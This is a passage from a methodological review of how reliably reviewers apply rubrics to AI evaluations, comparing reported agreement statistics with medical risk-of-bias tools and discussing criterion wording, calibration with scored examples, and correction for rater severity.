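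The effect of preparation is harder to assess. Both studies had a written rubric, a pilot, corrections to unclear rules and a requirement to point to evidence, so none of these alone guarantees high agreement. One difference is that Vishwarupe and colleagues trained their coders, while Angulo's coders had only the manual and the discussion of the pilot documents.

Training can also pass on rules that are not in the rubric. Vishwarupe's coders agreed on all 11 benchmarks when they scored how realistically each one reproduces a workflow. Under the published rubric, a benchmark gets 1 point if it includes a workflow or the use of tools. Both coders gave that point to Arena-Hard, a set of prompts for chatbots. The recorded reason was that the prompts came from real users, which does not make them a workflow or a tool. The coders seem to have understood the criterion more broadly than it was written,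 and new reviewers with only the published rubric might well give Arena-Hard a 0.

No single comparison can separate the effects of the questions, the documents and the training. A useful next step would be to give Vishwarupe's published rubric to two people who had no contact with the original team. If their kappa stayed near 0.85 and their scores matched the published ones, the questions would probably explain the high agreement. If their kappa fell towards 0.5, training would be a better explanation.

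### Reviews of machine learning and alignment papers

Some reviewers have used similar rubrics on research papers that are not about benchmarks. *NIPS* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed papers from a leading machine learning conference to see whether each gave the evidence needed to show that a new method works. The reviewers were asked, for example, whether a paper compares the method with an uninformed guess and whether it gives confidence intervals. They were deliberately not asked whether the statistics were done correctly. Two of three reviewers, drawn at random, read each paper. If they differed on any question, the third also read it, and the majority answer was used.

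Király and colleagues used three reviewers and simple questions but still could not settle the answers for two of 123 papers, which they left out. Small disagreements also add up. If two reviewers agreed 95% of the time on each of the seven main questions, and their errors were independent, they would agree on all seven for 70% of papers. Under the study's rule, the third reviewer would have to read the other 30%.

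Many questions had the same answer for a large majority of papers. Of the 121 papers that remained, 99% used real data and only 3% made a formal statistical comparison between methods. High agreement on questions like these would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers judge reliably.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for research on keeping AI systems safe, each with three possible scores. In an audit of eight published papers, agreement between reviewers reached a kappa of 0.79. Navaie reasonably presents this as evidence that the rubric is usable, but eight papers are too few to show which principles reviewers can score reliably. If each paper received one score per principle, the audit produced 64 pairs of scores. Scores on at least one principle, which calls for a structured account of uncertainty, were close to zero in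 every area of research, so agreement on it may have been easy.

A separate codebook by Navaie has five yes-or-no questions about the evidence in alignment papers. Only one person has used it so far, on ten papers, so there is no data on agreement yet. The registered plan is for two coders to score at least 30 papers. The first results suggest that some kappas will be hard to interpret. None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim, and nine had a substantial discussion of limitations. If the larger sample is similar, one or two disagreements could push kappa close to zero on either question.

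### Whether AI rubrics have done better than medical ones

The table brings together the studies that measured agreement. The coefficients are not the same, so only large differences between rows mean anything.

| Study | What the reviewers scored | Scored twice | Single criteria | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Content and quality of benchmark papers | 46 papers, 30 questions | Brennan-Prediger 0.07 to 0.95 | Mean 0.52 |
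| Angulo and colleagues | Disclosure in papers and reports | 29 documents, 8 criteria | Weighted kappa 0.00 to 0.35 | Pooled 0.46 |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Skills that benchmarks test | 16 benchmarks, 8 criteria | Kappa 0.58 to 1.00 | Pooled 0.87 |
| Navaie | Evidence in alignment papers | 8 papers, 8 principles | Not in the summary result | 0.79 |

Reviewers using AI rubrics have not clearly agreed more than reviewers using medical tools. The kappas of 0.00 to 0.35 for disclosure are close to the domain kappas for RoB 2 (0.04 to 0.45) and for PROBAST after training (0.17 to 0.40). The approximate kappas for the benchmark review vary more, from below zero to 0.63, but their median of 0.23 is in the same range. The two high figures for AI rubrics are similar to the kappas of 0.73 to 0.91 from medical teams that measured their own agreement, and should be treated with the same caution.

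If anything, the comparison favors the AI rubrics. Reviewers of a clinical trial have to judge whether a flaw could have distorted its result. Most of the questions in the AI studies are about what a paper contains, what it discloses or what a benchmark covers, which should be easier to judge. The benchmark review did include some questions about soundness. Reviewers usually agreed on whether the claims fit the definition, but almost every answer was "yes". Answers varied much more on how realistic the task was, and reviewers agreed on only 13 of 41 papers.

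These rubrics are also newer than Cochrane's tools. The documents AI rubrics cover range from a conference paper about one benchmark to a system card with dozens of tests, and they vary more than reports of clinical trials. Medical reviewers reach kappas of only 0.2 to 0.4 under better conditions, so similar figures for AI evaluations are not surprising.

None of these AI studies compared the final scores of two separate teams, which is where medicine found some of its lowest agreement. They also didn't measure agreement on an overall verdict, such as whether an evaluation's result deserves high or low trust. A regulator or customer who relies on a published rating of an AI evaluation would need both measurements to know whether another team would have reached the same conclusion.

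## Writing criteria that reviewers apply the same way

Some disagreements between reviewers come from the rubric's wording. Angulo's coders often scored different tests from the same report, disagreed about when a criterion applied and had to decide for themselves how much detail was enough. Rubric writers can settle many of these questions before scoring starts. The designers of ROBUST-RCT, a recent tool for rating clinical trials, tried to do this because they wanted something simpler than RoB 2.

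### From RoB 2 to ROBUST-RCT

*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) argues that RoB 2 sacrificed practicality for rigour. Reviewers may have to answer seven signalling questions for one domain, follow an algorithm and learn unfamiliar terms. The least experienced members of a team often do this work. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why teams often misapply the tool. They also criticise the "unclear" option in the original Cochrane tool, because reviewers could choose it even when a report gave them enough information to make a reasonable inference.

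A panel of 19 people started with 29 candidate items and settled on six core items, which cover the random sequence, its concealment, the blinding of participants, carers and outcome assessors, and patients left out of the analysis. Wang and colleagues say no earlier tool had used two of the panel's selection criteria: whether trial reports commonly contain the information needed to judge an item, and whether a non-expert can judge it easily.

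For each item, reviewers first record what happened, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, and then judge the resulting risk of bias. Earlier tools often merged these two steps, which Wang and colleagues consider a source of ambiguity. A team can leave the second step to its more experienced members for every item except the one on missing patients, which has its own procedure.

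The designers had 15 junior reviewers think aloud while applying draft criteria to difficult trials. Four of the first five misjudged an item on intention-to-treat analysis, which means analysing patients in the group they were assigned to. The panel dropped the item from the core items and moved part of it into the item on missing patients. Later testers rated the core items correctly, but a correct answer was one that matched the answers of two of the designers, and each tester rated only one trial.

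There is little evidence on reliability so far. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language*, had three medical students rate nine drug trials using the ROBUST-RCT manual, with an epidemiologist available for conceptual questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 (interval 0.30 to 0.68), compared with 0.16 for RoB 2 in the 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues. But the 0.16 is for the overall rating, which ROBUST-RCT does not have, and the 0.49 pools all six items, which can inflate kappa, as it did for Angulo's coders. The 0.49 also counts "probably low" against "definitely low" as a complete disagreement, which can lower it. The study is good evidence that beginners can use ROBUST-RCT, but no evidence that ROBUST-RCT is more reliable than RoB 2. To test that, the same reviewers would have to rate the same trials with both tools.

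### What to score, and from which documents

A reviewer of a report on an AI model could score one result, one benchmark or the whole report. Scoring single results is the most precise, because their quality can differ within a report, but it multiplies the work. The best unit can also vary by criterion. Under ROBUST-RCT's manual, *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in SysTematic reviews-for Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewers can rate the random sequence once per trial, but should rate blinding separately for each outcome if the risk of bias is likely to differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), the standard on which Reed's rubric for model reports was based, has a similar arrangement. Most of its criteria apply to each evaluation in a report, while those on interpreting the results can apply once to all of them. Someone should name the unit before scoring starts.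 If two reviewers differ on nearly every criterion for one document, they may have been scoring different things.

Reviewers also need a fixed list of documents to use as evidence. Under STREAM, only the model report counts. A developer that leaves a human baseline out of the report gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper includes one. This rule gives all reviewers the same evidence and readers a single place to look. It suits a rubric on reporting better than one on soundness, since reviewers need the original plan to spot selective reporting. If reviewers cite different files for the same criterion, the list is probably too loose.

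STREAM, like METRICS for radiomics, has criteria that apply only under certain conditions. Three apply only to tests graded by people, and three others only to tests graded by a model. Asking reviewers "does this apply?" before "was it done?" adds a question, but it shows which question they disagreed on. When a rubric combines the two questions, the disagreement usually appears as one reviewer marking "not applicable" and another marking 0. An analysis that treats "not applicable" as missing data would hide these cases, so they need to be counted separately.

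Compound questions cause similar trouble. McCaslin and colleagues preferred specific questions to vague ones about how developers had built a test. For example, they preferred to ask whether the report gives the question-writers' experience, and whether it says if anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A report may do only one of these. If a single question covers both, reviewers can quote the same passage, agree on what it means and still give different scores, because each cares more about a different half of the question.

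Compound questions are also hard to spot. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts look for faults in rubrics for grading AI models' answers. They found bundled or badly structured criteria in 26% of human-written rubrics and 60% of automatically generated ones, but the experts' agreement on this fault was only 0.54 (kappa). Even ROBUST-RCT may have a compound item. In *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials*, Sterne (2025) objects that its item on missing patients combines patients whose data are missing with patients whom researchers excluded for not following the treatment. Sterne has a stake in the argument as lead author of RoB 2, but the two groups do raise different problems. Splitting questions can also go too far, as Wang and colleagues' complaint about RoB 2's many questions shows.

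### Levels, anchors and evidence

According to *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pacheco and Riera, 2025), Cochrane's 1994 scale had a middle level, "moderate", which the original risk-of-bias tool replaced with "unclear" and RoB 2 brought back as "some concerns". ROBUST-RCT has four levels and no middle one. An extra level lets reviewers record another distinction, but also gives them another boundary to disagree about. Two levels are enough for a plain fact, such as whether a paper gives the number of test questions, and a third helps when partial disclosure is common. Four can work if each has a clear meaning. For several ROBUST-RCT items, "definitely" means that the report stated the fact and "probably" means that the reviewer inferred it. When a scale has too many levels, disagreements are concentrated between two neighbouring scores, or hardly anyone gives one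 of the scores.

Each level needs an anchor that describes what a reviewer would find in the document, because words like "adequate" let each reviewer set the threshold. For example, the ROBUST-RCT form (Wang, 2025) covers trials in which the people measuring an outcome knew who had received which treatment. It rates the risk of bias as "definitely low" for deaths from any cause, "probably low" for laboratory measurements, "probably high" for deaths from a specific cause and "definitely high" for symptom scores.

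Anchors must also distinguish similar criteria. Vishwarupe and colleagues had one criterion for remembering what a user said and another for building a shared understanding with the user. A benchmark got top marks on the second only if it directly tested behaviour such as clearing up a misunderstanding. When an anchor is vague, one reviewer may consistently score higher than the other.

Requiring a quoted passage for every score slows reviewers down but, as with the medical tools, helps a team tell whether reviewers disagree because one missed a passage or because they read it differently. Cochrane planned to ask for quotations "where appropriate" as early as 2007, and ROBUST-RCT's form has a box for the support behind each judgement. But quotations are hardest to supply where reviewers most need them. Dhrangadhariya (2026) found that marking supporting text in trial reports remained difficult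 for subjective questions and for questions the reports did not address. Vishwarupe's coders had to quote a passage only for scores above 0, which made 0 the easiest score to give. A rubric can correct for this by having reviewers list the sections they checked and the search terms they used before they give a 0.

The last choice is how to score missing information. A rubric on disclosure can give it a 0, but that would be unfair in a rubric on soundness, because developers may have taken a precaution without mentioning it. An "unclear" or "no information" option avoids this problem, but reviewers differ in how readily they use it. In *Effects of traditional Chinese mind–body exercises on depressive symptoms*, two reviewers rated 30 trials with RoB 2. Before discussion, kappa was 0.12 for the randomisation process, usually one of the easier domains, and 0.05 for missing outcome data. The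 review attributes the low agreement to uncertainty about how to interpret the trial reports.

ROBUST-RCT instead tells reviewers what to infer. With RoB 2, three reviewers could rate the report with incompletely described envelopes three ways. With ROBUST-RCT, the risk is "probably low" if this was a drug trial in which neither patients nor carers knew the treatment, because a pharmacy would normally have prepared the containers for each patient. Otherwise it is "probably high". All three reviewers should now give the same rating, but because they are still guessing, they could all be wrong.

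These rules also need to be in one place. According to the manual, a trial that says assignments were concealed, without saying how, is at "probably low" risk. The form leaves out this rule, and its instructions put an unblinded trial that gives no details of the method at "probably high" risk. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same sentence because only one had the manual.

AI developers sometimes have good reason to leave information out, for instance because it could help someone build a weapon. STREAM does not penalise this if the report confirms that an independent party received the details, and that party vouches for them.

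### Rewriting one criterion

Elicitation is how testers get a model to show what it can do, including the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. STREAM's summary checklist asks whether a report describes elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", although the full standard sets out what earns partial and full credit. Suppose a rubric had only the criterion "elicitation is adequately described", with the answers "yes", "partly" and "no", and three reviewers applied it to this invented report:

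> We tested the model on 120 questions about laboratory work, using our standard prompt. The model could search the web and run Python code, and had several attempts at each question. It scored 61%.

One reviewer answers "yes" because the report mentions the prompt, the tools and the attempts. Another answers "partly" because "several" is vague. A third answers "no" because nobody could repeat the test from this description. All three agree on the facts, and their answers vary only because they interpret "adequately" in different ways.

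The rewritten criterion should name the 61% result as the unit and this report as the document. It should split elicitation into prompt, tools and attempts. "Adequately" covers two questions: whether the report gives the details, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Only the first belongs in these criteria. Each part also needs an applicability question, and each level needs an anchor.

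| Criterion | Does it apply? | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, if testers prompted the model | Gives the full wording | Describes the instructions but not the full wording | Does neither |
| Tools | Yes, unless the report says the model had none | Names the tools and any limits on their use, or says there were no limits | Names at least one tool but does not mention limits | Names no tools, or does not say whether the model had any |
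| Attempts | Yes, if testers prompted the model | Gives the number per question and, if more than one, how they produced the score | Gives only one of these when both are needed | Gives neither |

Reviewers using this version should give the report 0 for the prompt, 1 for tools and 0 for attempts, because "our standard prompt" doesn't describe the instructions and "several" is not a number. Each reviewer would copy the sentence about web search and Python to support the 1, and record where they looked before giving each 0. Reviewers might still disagree about whether a report describes the instructions if its only detail is that the prompt encouraged careful reasoning.

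A developer could earn full marks by printing a careless prompt in full, naming the one tool the model could use, and stating that the model could use it only once and had one attempt at each question. The report would be clear, but the test might badly underestimate the model's abilities.

### What narrow criteria leave out

As this example shows, the main objection to narrow criteria is that agreement can rise because reviewers are answering an easier and less important question. An extreme case is the Composite Quality Score, another tool for clinical trials. *Inter-rater reliability of the extended Composite Quality Score (CQS-2)* reports that four raters scored 45 trial reports and reached a Brennan-Prediger coefficient of 1.00. *Application of the Composite Quality Score (CQS-2B) versus Cochrane's Risk of Bias* lists the current version's four yes-or-no criteria. A trial meets one if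 the text reports randomisation "in some form", and another if each treatment group has at least 100 patients. Reviewers can hardly disagree about these criteria, but a trial could meet both and still measure the wrong outcome.

ROBUST-RCT also does not require reviewers to answer some difficult questions. One is whether patients in one group received more additional treatments than those in the other. The panel thought this too complex for many junior reviewers and made it optional. Selective reporting is optional too. Sterne calls the tool "a backwards step" and gives examples of facts that reviewers can record without learning whether a result is biased. In one, 40% of heart patients assigned to treatment without an artery-opening procedure later had the procedure. That need not bias a comparison of the two initial treatment plans.

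Fixed cut-offs don't solve the problem either. Each review team sets its own percentages of missing patients for the four levels of risk. Sterne argues that there is no meaningful way to choose these percentages and that different ones will lead to different judgements. Teams' own cut-offs for the Cochrane tools have the same problem.

Qi and colleagues found that human-written rubrics used subjective terms less often than automatically generated ones (53% against 87%), but more often had the wrong objective or overly strict requirements (63% against 20%). These results are consistent with a trade-off between these two kinds of flaw, but the rubrics came from different sources, so other differences could explain them.

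If criteria for judging AI evaluations are chosen because reviewers apply them the same way, the question most likely to be dropped is whether the test measures the claimed ability. Searching a paper for particular words can't settle whether 120 written questions measure a model's ability to help in a real laboratory. If reviewers agree on this question no more than chance would produce, a single reviewer's score is of little use, however important the question is, but the reasons behind the score may still be useful.

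Another reply is to establish the facts first. Reviewers can record what the developers claim, what the questions require and whether the developers compared test results with performance in a laboratory. Experienced reviewers can then judge whether the evidence supports the claim. They may still disagree, but they will be working from the same facts. A rubric limited to reporting can also be useful if its name and instructions make the limit clear. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, state that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluation it describes is highly flawed.

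The best reply is to keep the difficult criterion but report it separately, with each reviewer's score and reasons. For the invented test, one reviewer might think the questions measure practical skill well because they are based on failed experiments, while another might think they measure it poorly because the model never has to notice a fault for itself. A reader learns more from these two judgements than from their average. Reporting both takes more space and will frustrate anyone who wants a single number, but leaving the criterion out would make the evaluation look better understood than it is.

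### Combining criteria into an overall rating

ROBUST-RCT has no overall rating, and Sterne asks how reviewers should use it in GRADE without one. Regulators and customers deciding whether to trust an AI evaluation will also often want a single verdict.

Weighted totals, like the averages used for trials, reduce the effect of small disagreements but can hide a serious flaw, and someone has to justify the weights. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, each worth up to 2 points. One evaluation gets 2 on seven criteria and 0 on contamination, while another gets 2 on six and 1 on two. Both total 14 out of 16. If each evaluation's lowest criterion score is used instead, they get 0 and 1. That difference is useful if contamination has made the first result meaningless, but the rule would be too harsh if the 0 were only for not printing the prompt.

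A worst-criterion rule also becomes stricter with each added criterion. Suppose an evaluation has no real flaws, and two reviewers each wrongly fail it on any given criterion 5% of the time, with independent errors.

| Number of criteria | Chance that a reviewer fails the evaluation | Chance that the two reviewers disagree overall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 24% |
| 8 | 34% | 45% |
| 30 | 79% | 34% |

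The reviewers agree more often with 30 criteria than with eight, but only because both usually fail a sound evaluation.

Something similar may explain the perfect agreement on the Composite Quality Score. Its criterion scores are multiplied together, so a single 0 makes the overall score 0. *The composite quality score for the appraisal of prospective controlled clinical therapy* argues that meeting any number of criteria cannot prove a trial sound, while one error may be enough to ruin it. The first version of the tool rated 99.7% of 683 dental trials at high risk of bias. If the 45 reports in the reliability study were similar, raters giving random verdicts at that rate would reach an agreement coefficient of about 0.99, so the observed 1.00 is weak evidence that they could recognise a sound trial. The tool also fails trials for having small samples, which make results imprecise but not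 necessarily biased. Wang and colleagues deliberately left imprecision out of ROBUST-RCT.

A compromise is to apply the worst-criterion rule only to two or three flaws that would make a result unusable, such as leaked answers or a faulty answer key, and only if reviewers can identify them consistently. The other scores can appear next to the rating without being added up. Whether the test measures the claimed ability may also decide the overall rating, even though reviewers often disagree about it. When they do, the rating should show the split, for example "low trust, according to two of three reviewers".

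## Training reviewers with scored examples

Even a carefully worded criterion leaves some cases open. For example, the rewritten criterion for prompts doesn't settle how to score a report that mentions only that the prompt encouraged careful reasoning. Rubric writers can show reviewers a similar report, with the score it should get and the reason, since few reviewers would read a separate rule for every such case. Calibration, which means bringing reviewers to a shared standard before they start scoring, often uses examples like this. It can greatly improve agreement within a team, but the team may still disagree with outsiders. On one criterion in a small medical trial, two trained beginners agreed perfectly with each other, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41.

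### How calibration works

Two or more experienced people first score a set of real evaluations independently, settle their differences, and write down a reference score and a reason for each criterion. New reviewers study some of these scored examples alongside the rubric. They then score practice evaluations alone, compare their answers with the reference scores and reasons, and discuss the differences with a trainer. They score a fresh set of evaluations as a qualifying test, and only those who pass go on to score live evaluations.

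The table shows what scored examples for the prompt criterion might look like, using invented reports.

| What the report contains | Reference score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A remark that the prompt "encouraged careful reasoning" | 0 | This is one feature of the prompt, and the reader still doesn't know what it told the model to do |
| A statement that the prompt asked for reasoning in steps and then one of four answers | 1 | The reader knows the instructions but not their wording |
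| An appendix with the question template, but not the general instructions that came before it | 1 | Part of the wording is missing |
| An appendix with everything the model received | 2 | The full wording is there |

Reviewers should commit to a score before they see the reference score, because afterwards they can easily believe they would have given the same one. Practice also seems to improve accuracy more than explanation does. *Rater training* describes an experiment that separated the parts of a training course. Practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings strengthened the effect. The course's teaching content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than a control group.

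Many weak reviewers will pass a short qualifying test. If the pass mark is 80%, a reviewer who gives the reference score 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a test with ten cases and a 16% chance with 30 cases. For a reviewer who gives the reference score 90% of the time, the chances are 93% and 97%. The test should also include enough cases with uncommon scores. If eight of the ten cases deserve a 0 on some criterion, a reviewer can pass on that criterion by always answering 0.

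### Choosing examples and keeping them current

The most useful examples are close to the boundary between two levels, like the first two in the table. One way to find them is to look at where reviewers have already disagreed. Fourcade, Boutron and colleagues did this in *Development and Evaluation of a Pedagogical Tool to Improve Understanding of a Quality Checklist* (2007), for a checklist used to rate trials of surgery, rehabilitation and other non-drug treatments. A developer of the checklist and a first-time user independently rated the same reports, then picked out passages that were well reported, badly reported or a frequent cause of disagreement.

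Fourcade and colleagues' online course gave every item similar practice, although some items needed much more than others. When they later tested trained and untrained reviewers, about 80% of answers were correct for the item on how the trial produced its random sequence, but only 29% for the item on precautions against biased measurement of the outcome. They suggest spending more of the training on items like the second.

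The set of examples also needs a few clear cases at each level and should cover the kinds of document reviewers will see. Angulo's two coders still disagreed about when a criterion applied after they had both received the same written clarification. A scored example of an agent with access to a code repository might have helped more. A case that the experienced scorers cannot settle can still be useful for discussion, but it should not be used in a qualifying test.

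The effects of training can wear off. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers who took a self-taught course found more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement did not last. Reviewers can also gradually become stricter or more lenient. A team can detect this by mixing evaluations with known reference scores into reviewers' regular work without telling them which ones they are. If a reviewer's scores start to differ from the reference scores, the team can retrain that reviewer and check the scores they have given since their last match.

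A handful of seeded cases gives only a rough warning that a reviewer's accuracy has declined. Suppose accuracy on a criterion falls from 90% to 70%, and the team investigates whenever a reviewer misses at least two of five seeded cases. The team would catch the decline 47% of the time, and would investigate a reviewer whose accuracy was still 90% about 8% of the time. Recording the direction of the misses also helps, since several scores that are one step too high suggest growing leniency. Reviewers may recognise well-known benchmarks, so obscure ones make better seeds.

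Examples need replacing as evaluation methods change. A set drawn from multiple-choice benchmarks won't prepare reviewers for a test in which an agent works for hours with a browser and a file system. But a team that replaces all its examples at once can no longer tell whether rising scores come from better evaluations or a more lenient standard. It should keep some old examples that are still relevant and have current reviewers rescore them without seeing the original scores. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, a study of doctors who review medical reports on people's ability to work, similarly recommends regular workshops in which all reviewers judge and discuss the same reports, which have reference reviews.

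### Evidence from medical rating tools

da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) report the most direct test of this kind of training in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias*. They randomly assigned four doctoral students to two levels of preparation. All four attended a one-hour lecture on the original Cochrane risk-of-bias tool. Two of them also received written rules for trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis, rated ten practice papers, and discussed their ratings with an experienced reviewer after the fifth and tenth papers. This took about eight hours in total. Each pair then rated 56 trials.

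Within the trained pair, kappa ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the items, compared with 0.00 to 0.38 within the other pair. When the researchers compared each pair's settled ratings with those of two experts, kappa was 0.41 to 0.90 for the trained pair and 0.10 to 0.81 for the other. The trained pair did better on every item, but the difference was statistically significant only for allocation concealment and missing outcome data.

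These effects are large, but each group had only one pair of students. The p-values come from resampling the ratings of the 56 trials, so they provide little evidence about whether training would help other students. The trained pair may simply have been more careful. All four students also guessed correctly which training they had received. Da Costa and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend repeating it with more raters.

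Minozzi and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.42 with RoB 2 in 2022 using their own written instructions, but their study had no control group. Before writing the instructions, the four experienced raters tried the tool on five trials and reached an overall kappa of −0.15. With the instructions, kappa was only 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11. The first five were apparently the same trials the raters had already tried and discussed, yet agreement on them was still poor. The higher kappa for the other 11 may reflect practice or easier trials as well as the instructions, and a kappa from five trials is very uncertain.

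Tailored guidance also seems to help with ROBINS-I, the tool for studies without random assignment. *Customized guidance/training improved the psychometric properties of methodologically rigorous risk of bias instruments* (Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, 2021) tested seven reviewers before and after training. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves After Customized Training* (2021), the reviewers first rated 44 studies using only the 53 pages of public guidance. They then received a shorter guide written for the topic and rated the same studies again after several weeks.

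In *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues report that agreement between individual reviewers on the overall rating rose after training and guidance from "poor" (an AC1 below 0.10) to "fair" (0.21 to 0.40). Agreement between the ratings that two pairs of reviewers settled on rose from "poor" to "near perfect" (0.81 to 0.99), and the average time per study fell from 48 to 36 minutes. However, individual reviewers' agreement on whether researchers had classified the treatments correctly fell from "moderate" to "slight", so a guide can reduce agreement on one criterion while improving it on the rest.

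The gain in agreement between pairs is striking because the reviewers came from six centres. But a high AC1 does not show that the pairs became better at telling studies apart. The GRADE Working Group argues that familiarity alone cannot explain the improvement, because reviewers' ratings before and after training were poorly correlated. The ratings did change a lot, but a second reading could also have changed them.

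Written rules are not always enough to make reviewers agree. Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012), in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*, piloted the original Cochrane tool and wrote decision rules for it, but agreement between individual reviewers was still only "fair" on every domain except sequence generation. Pairs from four centres generally agreed even less. On most domains, the reviewers had found the same information in the reports but interpreted it differently.

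The same researchers tested the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, and one item had a useful rule. Clinical experts had set in advance, for each review question, the minimum time a study should follow people, and reviewers' agreement on whether follow-up was long enough was "substantial". Elsewhere on the scale, reviewers found the decision rules vague and often could not tell a "truly" representative group of patients from a "somewhat" representative one.

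### Evidence from other kinds of reviewing

Personnel researchers have studied rater training for decades. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 review, covers four kinds of training for people who rate employees. The closest to calibration is frame-of-reference training, in which a trainer explains each dimension, describes behaviour at each level, has trainees rate a practice performance and explains the target scores. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the review in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, though the improvement is larger on some measures of accuracy than on others. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pooled data from four studies of frame-of-reference training and found that it worked best for identifying poor performance.

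Training with scored examples might similarly help reviewers spot weak AI evaluations, but a system card with dozens of tests is much harder to rate than a short video of a meeting. The results don't always carry over even to other practical skills. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they rated trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect.

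In education, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies for *The use of scoring rubrics*. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they score criteria separately, are specific to the topic and come with examples or rater training, but that a rubric does not by itself make judgements valid.

Trials with people who review research have been less encouraging. Fourcade and colleagues randomly assigned 78 clinicians and reviewers to their online course or to the checklist's written guide alone. The share of correct answers differed by 0.5 percentage points between the groups, with an interval from −5.1 to 6.1. Most participants had already published a meta-analysis, so they may have had less to learn than da Costa's students. They also practised on short passages without a trainer. Some answers marked wrong may have followed another defensible convention,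 since reviewers disagree about whether a sealed envelope must also be opaque.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials in journals and funding bodies. In the one trial that counted errors, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Training had little or no effect on the quality of reviews, as judged by editors and others, though most trials were small.

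One of the ten trials appears to show a large gain in agreement, but it tested only whether reviewers knew the rating scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, studied 75 professors and showed some of them an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it, although the intervals overlapped widely. The professors didn't read any grant proposals. They matched four descriptions, such as "strong but with numerous minor weaknesses", to the scale's numbers, which is much easier than judging whether a real proposal has numerous minor weaknesses.

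Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training in the context of peer review*, used real documents. They gave doctors a three-day course in reviewing reports on people's capacity to work. The 26 newly trained doctors then reviewed three reports and reached a kappa of 0.39 on the main criterion. Nineteen doctors from an earlier, less structured course had reached 0.12, but the difference was not significant. What appear to be the same 19 doctors had reached 0.37 on a larger set of reports, so their low score in the comparison may be due more to the choice of reports than to the older course.

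Together, these studies favour practice on whole documents, topic-specific rules and quick feedback, especially for beginners. They do not show how much each contributes, and none tested reviewers of AI evaluations. A team that trains its reviewers should therefore measure their agreement on new cases before and after training.

### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

Trained reviewers, like Vishwarupe's coders, can still differ in severity, meaning how high a standard they apply. Two reviewers may rank evaluations identically but give them different scores.

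The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and corrects for it. Michael Linacre developed it in 1989 from Georg Rasch's earlier model for test scores. It describes the chance that an evaluation gets a score of k on a criterion instead of the next score down:

ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = B − D − C − F<sub>k</sub>

B is the quality of the evaluation, D is the difficulty of the criterion, C is the severity of the reviewer, and F<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of the step from a score of k − 1 to k. A stricter reviewer has a higher C, which lowers the odds of the higher score just as a harder criterion does.

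Suppose three evaluations have qualities of 2, 0 and −2. A lenient reviewer (C = −1) and a strict one (C = 1) score them on eight equally difficult criteria, each worth up to 2 points. If D is 0 and the two steps have difficulties of −1 and 1, the model predicts these average totals out of 16:

| Evaluation | Quality (B) | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 15.0 | 11.2 |
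| Second | 0 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Third | −2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Both reviewers ranked the evaluations in the same order. But if the strict reviewer scored only the first and the lenient reviewer only the second, both evaluations would get about 11.2, although the first is much better. With a pass mark of 10, the second evaluation would pass or fail depending on who reviewed it. The gap between the reviewers is 3.8 points for the first and third evaluations and about 6.5 for the second, so adding a fixed number of points to the strict reviewer's totals would not remove it. The model estimates the difference in severity and removes it before comparing the evaluations.

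Separating a reviewer's strictness from the quality of the evaluations requires some overlap in what reviewers score. If two reviewers have no evaluations in common and no chain of other reviewers connects them, low scores from one could mean either a strict reviewer or weak evaluations. Having both score the same seeded cases can provide the connection.

The model cannot resolve disagreement about which evaluation is better. It also treats each reviewer as equally strict throughout, so it will miscorrect the scores of someone who is harsh about contamination and generous about everything else. Analysts can look for such patterns in the differences between actual and predicted scores, but they need many scores per reviewer to find them. The model cannot show who is right either. It usually sets the average reviewer's severity at zero, so if the whole panel is too lenient, the corrected scores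 will be too high. In practice, a developer may receive a corrected score that no reviewer gave.

Telling reviewers how their scores compare with everyone else's is simpler, but may not work. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tried it with 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation. Some received two reports comparing their own scores with the committee's, and the others received one general report. Agreement on proposals' scores improved no more in the first group than in the second, and stayed very low in both.

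### Two objections to scored examples

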